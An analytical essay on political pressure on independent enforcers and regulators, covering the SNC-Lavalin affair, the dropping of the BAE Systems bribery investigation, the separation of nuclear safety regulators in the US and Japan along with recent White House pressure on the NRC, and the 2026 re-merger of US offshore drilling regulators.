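Wilson-Raybould estimated that there were about ten calls and ten meetings, involving eleven people. Of the fifteen conversations in the table, seven were with her personally, and eleven took place after she told Trudeau on 17 September that she had made up her mind. The total overstates the pressure a little, because she started some of the conversations. She sought out Morneau to tell him that his staff must stop, and the case was one of several subjects she wanted to discuss at dinner with Butts.

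The participants also remember the conversations differently. According to Wilson-Raybould's notes, she told Bouchard and Marques on 22 November that they were interfering. Both men testified that she did not say this and seemed open to hearing about her options. She recorded the last call, so what was said in it is not in doubt. Wernick told her that Trudeau was "going to find a way to get it done, one way or another".

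The economic case had surprisingly little evidence behind it, given how hard so many people pressed it. Trudeau spoke of about 9,000 jobs at risk, but Morneau admitted that his office had never studied the economic effects. The threat to leave Montreal was also doubtful, because the company had reportedly promised the Caisse de dépôt, a Quebec investment fund that had lent it money, to keep its headquarters in the city until 2024. On or around 23 October, Bouchard spoke to the head of the Caisse and understood that the fund was working to prevent a move. Three days later, Bouchard raised the possibility of a move with Wilson-Raybould's chief of staff. Nobody told Wilson-Raybould about his conversation with the Caisse. There was still some danger, because the company could have sold its best divisions or reorganised itself abroad, but she had no reliable way to judge how large it was.

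Trudeau's advisers were also talking to SNC-Lavalin while the company was challenging the government's own prosecutor in court. On 19 October SNC-Lavalin asked the Federal Court to overturn the DPP's refusal. It also obtained legal opinions from Frank Iacobucci and John Major, the retired Supreme Court judges who had written the *Krieger* judgment on the Attorney General's independence, and its representatives passed the opinions to the prime minister's office. The advisers then urged Wilson-Raybould to consult someone like Beverley McLachlin, a former chief justice. They did not tell Wilson-Raybould about the opinions or that Iacobucci had already approached McLachlin.

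### The resignations and the plea

On 7 January 2019 Trudeau told Wilson-Raybould that he was moving her to another post, and David Lametti replaced her a week later. Trudeau said Brison's departure from the Cabinet had forced a reshuffle. An article on Slaw said it was difficult to see the move as anything but the removal of someone who would not go along. Dion treated her removal as irrelevant to his inquiry, so he made no finding on whether it was a punishment.

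The *Globe and Mail* reported the pressure on 7 February. Wilson-Raybould resigned from the Cabinet five days later, and Butts resigned soon after. Another minister, Jane Philpott, resigned on 4 March, saying she had lost confidence in how the government was handling the affair. Wernick had left by the end of May. In March, the Federal Court rejected the company's challenge to the DPP's decision.

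On 18 December 2019 a subsidiary, SNC-Lavalin Construction, pleaded guilty to one count of fraud over its work in Libya and accepted a fine of C$280 million, payable over five years. Prosecutors dropped the remaining charges, including bribery. Lametti had not issued a directive. The company said it expected to stay eligible for public contracts, and it avoided the ban that had alarmed ministers. The outcome shows that a remediation agreement was not the only way to protect the jobs, though it does not prove that the political pressure had no effect.

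### How the Ethics Commissioner reached his finding

Dion published his report on 14 August 2019. He applied section 9 of the Conflict of Interest Act, which forbids office-holders from using their position to try to influence someone's decision in order to "improperly further another person's private interests", whether or not the attempt succeeds. He refused to consider whether Wilson-Raybould had decided well, because he thought that neither he nor Trudeau should judge that.

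Dion first asked whether Trudeau had tried to influence Wilson-Raybould, and found four attempts: the meeting on 17 September, the requests in October that she intervene in the court case, the campaign for outside advice and Wernick's call. Trudeau took part personally only in the first. Trudeau's lawyers argued that he could not be held responsible for his staff's actions, but Dion held that they were following a general direction Trudeau had set in September and never withdrawn. Dion relied partly on inference for the call, because he found it hard to imagine that Wernick would have spoken that way without knowing Trudeau's position.

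An agreement would clearly have served SNC-Lavalin's private interests, since the company had a great deal of money at stake. But almost any government decision serves somebody's private interests, so the case depended on the meaning of "improperly". Dion took it to mean acting against the public interest, either by exceeding a legal power or by breaking a rule, a convention or an established process. The convention here was the Shawcross doctrine.

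He found that Trudeau's side had broken it. They had put party-political considerations to Wilson-Raybould or her staff four times, and had kept negotiating with the company's lawyers while the case was before a court. They had also raised the matter so often after she refused that he considered the pressure "tantamount to political direction", even though nobody had given her an order. He concluded that Trudeau had broken the Act, which provides no penalty for this breach.

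Part of Dion's reasoning goes too far. He said the public interest in the case was so entangled with the company's own that Trudeau could not properly put any argument about either to the Attorney General. On that view, a minister could not have told her even once that pensions were at risk, though Shawcross plainly allowed ministers to do so. The electoral arguments and the repetition would have been enough to support Dion's finding without this point.

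The inquiry was also incomplete. Nine witnesses said they had relevant information that Cabinet secrecy prevented them from disclosing, and the Clerk of the Privy Council, who heads the civil service, refused to release it. Dion objected that the people he was supposed to police were deciding what evidence he could see.

### Were ministers only giving context?

Trudeau said he never told Wilson-Raybould what to decide, but wanted to be sure she had properly considered an option that Parliament had only just created, and that somebody could explain the outcome to the people it affected. Her own deputy minister had been the first to suggest outside advice. Wernick added that no decision she made could be final before the trial ended, because new facts might come up. Murphy supports a version of this position in *The Attorney General, Politics, and the Public Interest*, which argues that an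 Attorney General has a duty to consult the Cabinet and the prime minister when circumstances warrant it, and defends respectful debate among ministers.

This defence works fairly well for the first approaches under the rules Shawcross set out in 1951. Leaving aside the bar in the Criminal Code, ministers were entitled to tell Wilson-Raybould about threatened jobs, and she told MPs that colleagues may properly raise such considerations. Trudeau's lawyers also accused her of breaking the first rule, the duty to learn the relevant facts, by deferring to the DPP without much thought. Her consultations in early September make that hard to accept, though her deputy thought she could have used more information. She was free to decline the outside opinion because Shawcross said an Attorney General may choose whether to consult.

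The defence gets weaker with each later conversation. Ministers may not tell the Attorney General what to decide, and Trudeau testified that he hoped she would get the DPP to reconsider. Asking her to "find a solution" when she had already decided could only mean asking for a different decision. Wernick testified that he had no view about the outcome, and Trudeau denied asking him to use such stark language. But a minister who hears from the country's most senior official that the prime minister will get his way has good reason to fear for her job, whatever the official intended. Even people who think ministers may argue with an Attorney General as vigorously as they like should count that as pressure.

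Shawcross also ruled out any consideration of the government's political fortunes. Wernick had an innocent explanation for mentioning the Quebec election, since federal ministers by convention avoid disturbing provincial campaigns. That does not explain Bouchard's remark on 26 October that "we need to be re-elected". Bouchard replied that his job was to give political advice, which is true, but he was employed to advise Trudeau.

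New facts could have justified asking her to reconsider. The company's shares fell 14% when it announced the DPP's refusal in October, and it began to talk more seriously about breaking itself up, but she had already weighed that danger. She would have learned something new from Bouchard's conversation with the Caisse, but it weighed against asking her to reconsider.

### McLellan's advice and what Canada adopted

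In March 2019 Trudeau asked Anne McLellan, a former Liberal Attorney General, whether Canada should stop giving the jobs of Attorney General and Minister of Justice to the same person. He released her report on the same day as Dion's. McLellan (2019) advised against a split. She thought the real source of pressure was the prime minister's power to dismiss the Attorney General, which a split would not change. She also thought ministers pay more attention to legal advice from a colleague in the Cabinet who understands their politics.

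Her argument holds for dismissal but leaves out part of the problem in this case. One witness told Dion that he saw no difference between talking to Wilson-Raybould about legal policy and about a prosecution. The difference might have been more obvious with a separate Attorney General who had no policies to discuss. McLellan recommended training to address that kind of confusion.

She also considered removing the Attorney General's power to instruct the DPP in particular cases, as two Canadian law professors had proposed. She rejected this because an elected politician should answer for decisions with large public consequences. She quoted another professor, Kent Roach, who warned that an insulated DPP might be more vulnerable to exaggerated claims about the national interest, because someone outside the Cabinet is badly placed to question them. The claims about the Montreal headquarters make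 his warning seem sensible, although in this case the Attorney General did not get the relevant information either.

She recommended a protocol for ministers who want to talk to the Attorney General about a prosecution. The Attorney General would normally start such a consultation, but a minister with relevant information could ask for one. Ministers would mostly make their points in writing, somebody would keep a record of any meeting, and political staff would stay out. Once the Attorney General had decided, nobody could raise the matter again without new facts. She defined pressure as open or implied threats or inducements, and counted persistence as a factor.

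Wells went through these rules in *The McLellan report would have ended the SNC affair before it* and concluded that they would have barred all the advisers who pursued Wilson-Raybould from playing any part.

The government promised to implement the recommendations, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Question Period Note* (2019). Lametti later signed Department of Justice Canada's *Protocol for the Conduct of Ministerial Public Interest Consultation*, which follows McLellan closely on written requests and new facts but is weaker on political staff. McLellan wanted the protocol to apply to them, but the adopted version lists only ministers, the Clerk's office and the public service. It says that requests must come from a minister, not staff, and that staff will "not normally" attend meetings. Nothing in it clearly stops an adviser from calling the Attorney General's chief of staff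 to ask how a case is going, and eight of the fifteen conversations in 2018 were with Wilson-Raybould's staff. It also sets no penalty and does not require anyone to publish the records.

The Public Prosecution Service of Canada records that in July 2023 Lametti carried out another of McLellan's recommendations by clarifying that an Attorney General who receives a notice may ask the DPP for more information. *Roles and Responsibilities of the Minister of Justice and Attorney General*, a 2025 ministerial briefing from Department of Justice Canada, states that one person still holds both offices and that ministers are to follow the protocol.

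### How the argument got past the DPP's protections

The DPP's formal protections worked in the sense that her decision stood, and Trudeau agreed that it would be improper to approach her directly. But the law required the DPP to notify the Attorney General, Wilson-Raybould, whose adviser passed the notice on to the prime minister's office, giving it early and detailed news of the decision. The outcome then depended on Wilson-Raybould alone, a politician without secure tenure who lost her post just over four months later.

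The rule that the Attorney General must publish any instruction to the DPP probably helped Wilson-Raybould. Her staff warned Trudeau's office at once that no Attorney General had ever given an instruction in a particular case, and doing so would have attracted much attention. The rule may also explain why the advisers kept proposing quieter routes, such as an informal word with the DPP or an outside opinion. If one of those had worked, the DPP might have changed her mind without a published instruction, and the public would have had no reason to ask why.

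An argument about jobs suits this kind of approach because ministers can make it sincerely, and it sounds like the public interest even when it matches the company's own request. SNC-Lavalin supplied most of the facts, and finance officials helped it work out which public-interest points to put to prosecutors. An enforcer who hears the same warning from a company, a finance minister and a prime minister's adviser may think each reached it independently, but here the minister and the adviser were largely repeating what the company had told them.

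## BAE Systems, Britain 2006 to 2008: dropping a case under a foreign threat

The Canadian prosecutor's decision survived months of argument about jobs. Robert Wardle, Director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), withstood similar arguments for a year while his office, which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, looked into allegations that the arms company BAE Systems had paid bribes in connection with its Saudi contracts. On 14 December 2006 he ended the investigation because Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop helping Britain against terrorism.

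### From an export contract to a security threat

The investigation began in July 2004 and concerned Al-Yamamah, a set of contracts to supply Saudi Arabia with military aircraft. BAE maintained that the Saudi government had approved any payments it made, which would make them lawful commissions. In October 2005 the SFO ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents. The High Court's *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008) gives the fullest account of what followed. BAE's lawyers sent a confidential memorandum to the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, asking him to halt the investigation. They warned that if the investigation continued, Britain would almost certainly lose its largest export contract in a decade. Goldsmith's office replied that he could not properly receive such a document in confidence, and it went to Wardle instead.

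Goldsmith and Wardle then wrote to ministers to ask for their views under the Shawcross rules. They quoted Article 5 of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, the model for Canada's ban on considering the national economic interest or foreign relations in bribery cases. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, replied that these considerations might still count in taking "an early view" of whether the investigation was viable. He set out what was at stake, including a planned sale of Typhoon fighter aircraft and Saudi help against terrorism. Matthew Cowie, who ran the case at the SFO, advised Wardle that any major inquiry into defence contracts would have economic and political consequences, so the SFO had to ignore them however serious they were. In January 2006 Goldsmith concluded that the investigation should go on.

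Later that year the SFO was about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. According to a *Sunday Times* report, Prince Bandar bin Sultan, a member of the Saudi royal family, told Tony Blair's chief of staff to get the investigation stopped, or Saudi Arabia would cancel the Typhoon purchase and end its intelligence and diplomatic cooperation. The government never expressly admitted this, but its lawyer told the court to proceed as if it were true. Bandar had no opportunity to give the court his account.

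Goldsmith at first resisted the pressure, and his office wrote on 3 October that if the case was sound, it would be wrong to drop it because of the threatened consequences. Helen Garlick, the SFO's assistant director, pointed out that ministers were repeating the previous year's arguments and that the harm they had predicted had not occurred. But Wardle then met three times with the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia, who told him that "British lives on British streets" were at risk. Wardle later said that his instinct had been to stand up to the threat, but that he began to doubt this after the first meeting.

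In early December Wardle considered offering BAE a chance to plead guilty to a limited corruption charge. Goldsmith had no objection, but his office suggested briefing Blair, who wrote to Goldsmith on 8 December. Blair based his appeal on counter-terrorism and peace in the Middle East. He acknowledged Article 5 but also mentioned the Typhoon negotiations, and said the decision was Goldsmith's alone. When they met three days later, Goldsmith worried that stopping the investigation would look like giving in to threats. Blair called it the clearest case for intervention in the public interest he had seen.

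On 13 December Goldsmith told the SFO that he doubted it could prove bribery. Wardle disagreed about the evidence. Garlick, who had been very sceptical in October, now asked how the SFO could defend its investigation if it led to "another 7/7", meaning the London bombings of July 2005. The same day, Wardle told Goldsmith that continuing would endanger British lives, and on 14 December he announced the end of the investigation. The SFO said in its statement that it had given no weight to commercial interests or the national economic interest.

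### How a security reason avoided Article 5

The OECD's published text of Article 5 leaves foreign bribery cases to each country's own rules, but says the handling of those cases "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest", the possible effect on relations with another state, or the identity of the people or companies involved. Countries need a shared rule because a country that tolerates bribery by its exporters can take contracts from countries that do not.

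The list of excluded considerations does not include national security. Wardle said he had acted to protect lives and that relations with Saudi Arabia had not influenced him "per se". He had some support for treating security separately, because Britain's code for prosecutors allowed them to consider it and the High Court accepted that the convention did not remove a state's right to protect its citizens.

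But the danger to security came from damage to relations with Saudi Arabia, which would share less intelligence if those relations broke down. Sharing intelligence was also itself part of those relations. A powerful state that wants to stop an investigation can usually find some security cooperation to withdraw. If prosecutors may always consider that loss, the ban on considering foreign relations has little effect in the cases where they need it.

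The High Court saw only one workable test, which would let a prosecutor rely on national security only where international law would excuse the state on grounds of necessity. That requires a grave and imminent peril and no other way to avert it. The judges declined to impose this test because the convention's members had given the job of interpreting the convention to the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, where they review one another's enforcement.

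The SNC-Lavalin case showed that "national economic interest" is no clearer. Davis (2023) asks whether the phrase applies when a prosecutor gives equal weight to job losses at home and abroad. A 2019 post on the Global Anticorruption Blog argued that Article 5 still badly needed clarification.

Blair's statements show how easily national security can be confused with diplomatic and economic interests. He told Goldsmith that British diplomacy in the Middle East was fundamentally a matter of national security too. In June 2007 he defended the decision by saying that the investigation would have wrecked a vital strategic relationship and led to the loss of thousands of British jobs. This does not prove that Wardle considered jobs, but a forbidden reason and a permitted one supported the same decision, and outsiders could not tell how much each contributed. An AI law that required enforcers to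 ignore investment but let them consider national security would create the same problem, particularly if the armed forces used the company's models.

### Why the Divisional Court ruled against Wardle

Two campaigning organisations, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, challenged the decision. On 10 April 2008 two judges in the High Court's Divisional Court ruled that Wardle had acted unlawfully because he had yielded to a threat aimed at the legal system. They did not question the government's estimate of the danger, which they said a court could not assess.

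The judges reasoned that Parliament had given the decision to the Director alone, and that an official who lets someone else dictate such a decision gives up the power to make it, even if the pressure comes from abroad. They thought it inconsistent for Wardle to stress his independence from British ministers while submitting to a foreign government. They held that an official may submit to a threat only after showing a court that there was "no alternative course open".

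The judges contrasted the case with that of Leila Khalid, a Palestinian hijacker whom Britain released in 1970 because her allies were threatening to kill hostages, who faced immediate death. In 2006 nobody had threatened to kill anyone, and lives would be lost only if Saudi intelligence learned of a planned attack and withheld the information. The judges also found no evidence that anyone had tried to persuade the Saudis to withdraw the threat, or had told them that a British court would overturn any decision to give in to it.

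The judges had two reasons for setting such a strict test. First, foreign governments would have less reason to make threats if they knew that courts would strike down a surrender. This argument relies on credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the promiser could not easily break it. Second, the judges feared that a future government could use a threat as a pretext for stopping a case it already disliked. They accepted Wardle's account of his reasons, but observed that ending this investigation suited ministers commercially and diplomatically.

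The argument about deterrence is reasonable, but it depends on the other government believing that British ministers cannot stop a prosecutor. The ambassador thought the Saudis would find that hard to accept. If he was right, a strict rule might not have prevented the threat, and people would have faced the risk of terrorism while Britain showed that it would keep to the rule.

### Why the House of Lords reversed the ruling

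The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling on 30 July 2008. According to the New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008), Lord Bingham said that the "no alternative" test was novel and that no earlier authority supported it. The legal blog Head of Legal explains that the lower court had relied on cases in which officials, unlike Wardle, did not have to weigh one public interest against another. Bingham therefore asked only whether Wardle had stayed within the discretion Parliament gave him when he put the protection of British lives above an important investigation.

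Bingham thought he had. Wardle had consulted the ambassador, whom Bingham called the most expert source available, and Goldsmith had left the decision to Wardle. New evidence also showed that the SFO had considered trying to persuade the Saudis to back down, but the ambassador thought this was hopeless. Bingham doubted that a responsible official could have decided otherwise. Baroness Hale thought Wardle could have, though she agreed that his decision was lawful.

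The Lords declined to interpret Article 5 because the convention was not part of British law and did not provide for courts to rule on its meaning. A British ruling might also have constrained the government in the Working Group. Transparency International complained in *TI (UK) regrets the end of the judicial review* (2008) that this left only the Working Group to decide whether Britain had broken the convention. Wardle had also testified that he would have stopped the investigation even if Article 5 forbade it. In the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the Working Group's examiners saw a danger in allowing this, because a future Director could make the same argument about the national economic interest.

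The best defence of Wardle is that he believed lives were at stake and took responsibility for the decision himself. He had resisted the commercial arguments, and he could not check the intelligence behind the security warnings. It would have been easier to accept Goldsmith's doubts about the evidence and avoid admitting that a threat had worked. According to Head of Legal, Hale praised him for refusing to do that. New Law Journal's *Decision right, message wrong* reported that she still found it "extremely distasteful" that an independent official should feel obliged to give way to threats.

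This is a strong defence of Wardle's conduct, but it is less useful for judging whether the government gave him good enough information, which the Lords did not have to decide.

### What the consultation missed

The OECD examiners were much more critical of the process. They found that Wardle's only direct source on the security risk was the ambassador. According to BAE's submission to the SFO, the ambassador had also taken part in the Typhoon negotiations. The SFO never consulted the security services directly. Goldsmith did so on 14 December, the day of the announcement, and Wardle said that nothing in that meeting affected his decision. The head of the service told Goldsmith that the Saudis might withdraw their cooperation, whereas the ambassador had told Wardle that they would.

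The examiners also found little sign that the government had looked for another solution. It could have consulted its allies, or complained to the United Nations Security Council about a threat to withhold help against terrorism. They saw no evidence that British officials had explained the SFO's independence to the Saudis again after the threat. The Lords excused Wardle because a prosecutor has no diplomatic access to a foreign government, but that does not excuse ministers and diplomats, who had such access.

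Wardle's own job was insecure too. The Attorney General could end his contract at any time, and in February 2007, soon after the two men had disagreed publicly about the evidence, Wardle received an extension of only one year. The examiners could not get an explanation for this. They recommended strengthening the rules on the Director's appointment and removal, and ending any power the Attorney General had to give directions in individual bribery cases.

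Even so, ministers largely followed the Shawcross rules. Goldsmith asked for their views, which they gave in writing, and Blair accepted that he could not make the decision. They raised the subject again after a refusal, as Trudeau's advisers did in the SNC-Lavalin case, but the threat was a new fact to report. The campaigners argued that Blair had gone too far by saying what he thought the public interest required. The government replied that ministers may give an opinion but not an instruction. The High Court thought Shawcross's words could be read either way and did not choose between the two readings.

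The Shawcross rules let ministers raise almost any consideration of public policy. Article 5 excludes some of those considerations, but Goldsmith's office did not send back the Cabinet Secretary's paper, which discussed them at length. The examiners concluded that consulting ministers is generally unsuitable in foreign bribery cases, and that any exceptional consultation should leave out the forbidden considerations. That would be hard in a case like this one, because nobody could have explained the security risk without mentioning relations with Saudi Arabia. The examiners also made a more practical proposal, that the stronger the forbidden reasons for dropping a case, the harder prosecutors should test the permitted reason ministers offer.

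The government's draft constitutional reform bill of 2008 would have made such testing harder. The Attorney General could have stopped an SFO investigation on national security grounds, and courts would have had to accept a minister's certificate as proof that the danger existed and that stopping was necessary. The examiners objected that this would encourage threats and prevent judges from asking about other motives or alternatives. The government said it would reconsider. The public had learned what happened mainly through litigation, because British law did not require Wardle to record his reasons and he had written down little beyond a short press release.

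### The settlements of 2010

BAE settled with American and British prosecutors in February 2010. In March it pleaded guilty in Washington to a conspiracy that included making false statements about its anti-bribery programme, and paid a $400 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BAE Systems PLC Pleads Guilty and Ordered to Pay $400 Million*. City AM's *BAE pleads guilty and pays fine* reported that the American inquiry had covered payments to secure contracts in Saudi Arabia as well as in central Europe. Garlick had warned Goldsmith in 2006 that the Americans might take up the case if Britain dropped it.

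The British settlement concerned a radar system BAE had sold to Tanzania. BAE admitted failing to keep adequate accounting records, and on 21 December 2010 the court fined it £500,000 and ordered it to pay £225,000 in costs, according to CMS's *BAE “accounting offence” settlement grudgingly allowed by Court*. BAE Systems (2010) put the whole British settlement at £30 million. BAE did not plead guilty to bribery in Britain or the United States.

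The judge, Mr Justice Bean, criticised the SFO for agreeing not to investigate anything else BAE had done before 2010, according to the Jamaica Observer's *BAE Systems fined US$775,000 in Tanzania radar case* (2010). In 2008 the OECD examiners had recommended that Britain consider reopening the Al-Yamamah investigation if the Saudi threat receded. The SFO's promise seems to have ruled that out.

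## Nuclear safety: separating the regulator from the promoter

The prosecutors in the SNC-Lavalin and BAE cases had no duty to save jobs or win export orders, so other people had to bring those arguments to them. Early nuclear regulators were in a more awkward position because governments wanted a new industry and made the same agency or ministry responsible for both promoting it and keeping it safe. The United States separated the two roles in 1975, and Japan did so in 2012, after the meltdowns at Fukushima.

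### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. In 1954 Congress made commercial nuclear power possible and told the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. According to the *History* page of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the safety work, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would stunt the industry's growth. Any safety regulator has to consider costs, but the AEC's commissioners also had a stake in the decision, because an expensive new requirement would slow the programme they were supposed to be building.

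According to the NRC, a growing number of critics in the 1960s said the AEC's rules were too lax on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. One of the worst disputes was about emergency cooling, which is meant to flood a reactor's core if the normal coolant escapes. Small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 suggested the water might not reach the core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some researchers from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted the evidence behind its cooling rules.

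By 1974 supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics that different agencies should regulate and promote it. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two successor agencies. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a separate research and development agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over promotion. Five commissioners run the NRC, and the law allows the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

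The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power, happened in 1979, four years after the split. The AEC had approved the reactor's construction and the NRC had licensed it to operate, so the accident provides little evidence about which arrangement was safer.

### The separation rule in the Convention on Nuclear Safety

After Three Mile Island and the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, governments negotiated the *Convention on nuclear safety* between 1992 and 1994, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (2024). Article 8(2) requires each country to take steps "to ensure an effective separation" between its regulator's functions and those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilisation of nuclear energy". The word "utilisation" extends the rule to whoever runs the power stations, which matters where the state owns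 them.

The rule requires countries to separate functions but leaves open whether the regulator must be a separate organisation. It also doesn't mention the ministers who appoint the regulator's head or set its budget, though Article 8(1) requires adequate authority, staff and money. Countries review one another's reports on how they apply the Convention, but face no penalty for failing to comply. Japan joined in the 1990s but still put its new safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

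### Japan before and after Fukushima

That agency was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi power station, owned by the electricity company TEPCO. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission to find out why. Its ten members included a seismologist, a science journalist and a former chief prosecutor, according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*. They held 900 hours of hearings and surveyed plant workers and displaced residents, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

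TEPCO said that nobody could have foreseen the Fukushima disaster. Japan's parliamentary commission rejected this in July 2012. It said that regulators and TEPCO's managers had "deliberately postponed decisions" or made ones that suited themselves, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). According to the summary in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and traced the collusion to how Japan organised regulation rather than to any individual's incompetence.

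The commission described NISA's relationship with TEPCO as regulatory capture. Capture is a different failure from political direction, though NISA's position in the industry ministry may have encouraged it. A regulator that depends on a company for technical knowledge can be captured in any ministry. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* read the report as blaming Japanese culture above all. If that reading is right, moving NISA would have achieved even less.

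In August 2011 the government announced that it would merge NISA with an advisory safety commission and move both to the Environment Ministry, according to Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?*. The Diet later chose a more independent design, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012. The authority is attached to the Environment Ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions. The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses. The law also restricts the authority's staff from transferring back to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that inspectors' careers don't depend on those ministries. This rule had exceptions in the first five years, and many of the original staff came from NISA.

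### The White House and the NRC since 2025

The NRC is still legally separate from the Department of Energy, but since 2025 President Donald Trump has pushed it to help expand nuclear power. By May of that year, the NRC had to send new reactor safety rules to the White House, which could edit them (NPR, 2025). On 23 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He wanted the country to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to supply energy-intensive industries such as AI, and he thought the NRC was an obstacle.

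The order made "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" part of the NRC's mission. It told the commission to:

- consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power when it licenses reactors
- decide on any new reactor within 18 months
- cut staff, though it could add some for licensing
- reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk
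- rewrite its regulations with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting unit

Trump had a reasonable case for some of this. Congress had said in 2024 that the NRC must not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour, which gives it little financial reason to hurry. Trump's main evidence was that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978 had gone into commercial operation. But high construction costs and slow growth in demand also discouraged electricity companies from building, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

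On 14 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029, according to Morgan Lewis' *Leadership at the NRC* (2025). The email dismissing him gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman later said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Hanson said the dismissal was without cause and illegal. He was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission, concerned a president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions.

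Even people who wanted more reactors objected. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional association of nuclear engineers and scientists, said that arbitrarily removing commissioners created uncertainty that could delay the expansion of nuclear power. An investor planning to run a reactor for decades has reason to worry if its licence looks like a political favour, since a later president may view it differently.

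Most of Trump's demands were general direction. He published them, they applied to every applicant, and Congress could object. A meeting in May 2025 is more troubling. Three people who knew about it told Camacho and Behr (2025, *DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear*) that a DOGE representative had told the NRC's chair and senior staff to expect to give "rubber stamp" approval to reactors that the Energy or Defense departments had tested. The representative named no company, but so few had reactors in those programmes that the staff could probably have worked out which applications he meant.

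The rule the NRC eventually adopted, in October 2026, is more careful than that. It allows applicants to rely on data from those departments' demonstration reactors, but they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Formally, the staff can still refuse a licence, but it is harder to know whether they feel free to do so after seeing a commissioner lose his job.

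In the summer of 2026 the NRC also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). That year it set a target of about a year for most hearings on disputed licences. These hearings will now start before its staff finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). That saves months, but objectors may have to start arguing before they know what the staff think. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts to novel and safety-significant questions. The committee's chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

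People who know the agency disagree about how much independence it has left. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, wrote that the days of setting safety standards without White House interference were over. The NRC's new chair, Ho Nieh, told Congress in April that the agency was not under attack (Portuondo 2026, *‘Not under attack’*). In May, a critic of the administration condemned Hanson's dismissal and the pressure from the White House, but said that some of the turbulence had subsided and that the NRC again had a full set of experienced commissioners (opening remarks, Senate Environment and Public Works Committee 2026).

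In 1974 Congress took promoting nuclear power out of the regulator's job, but the president still chose the commissioners. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) treats a regulator's relationship with its political overseers as a separate design question, called vertical structure. Being well separated from the Department of Energy gave the NRC little protection against a president who wanted more reactors and was prepared to dismiss a commissioner.

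### Offshore drilling: split in 2011, merged in 2026

The American offshore oil industry has been through this argument three times. Until 1982, one agency in the Department of the Interior sold offshore leases, while another supervised the drilling and collected the royalties. Poor accounting and outright theft of oil cost the government several hundred million dollars a year, and a congressional committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars", according to Carrigan's 2012 dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*. Interior therefore created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) to sell the leases, collect the money and regulate safety.

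In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and spilled several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Ken Salazar, the Interior Secretary, said the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had "three distinct and conflicting missions". He moved royalty collection to a separate office that October, and a year later he divided leasing and safety between two bureaus.

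Carrigan thinks Salazar's diagnosis was only partly right. Royalty collection can hardly have corrupted the safety inspectors, because they barely worked with the royalty collectors. In 2008, 56% of the agency's accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado, while most of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and only 5% in Colorado. Government auditors found that year that the offshore staff didn't pass oil companies' corrected production figures on to the royalty collectors.

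Leasing and safety were much more closely linked, since the same environmental study might serve both. Carrigan accepts that the agency put development ahead of safety here, but he attributes this mainly to politicians and a public that wanted more drilling. If he is right, the separate safety bureau was a limited remedy, because it still answered to the Interior Secretary, who also wanted the oil produced.

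On 10 July 2026 a later secretary, Doug Burgum, put leasing and safety back together in a new Marine Minerals Administration. His order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, says two bureaus duplicated management and made coordination harder. It also says the merger will help with the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which is a promotional aim. Royalties stay separate, but Carrigan's evidence suggests that this was the least important part of the split. The merger undoes the separation of leasing from safety, which dealt with the more serious conflict.

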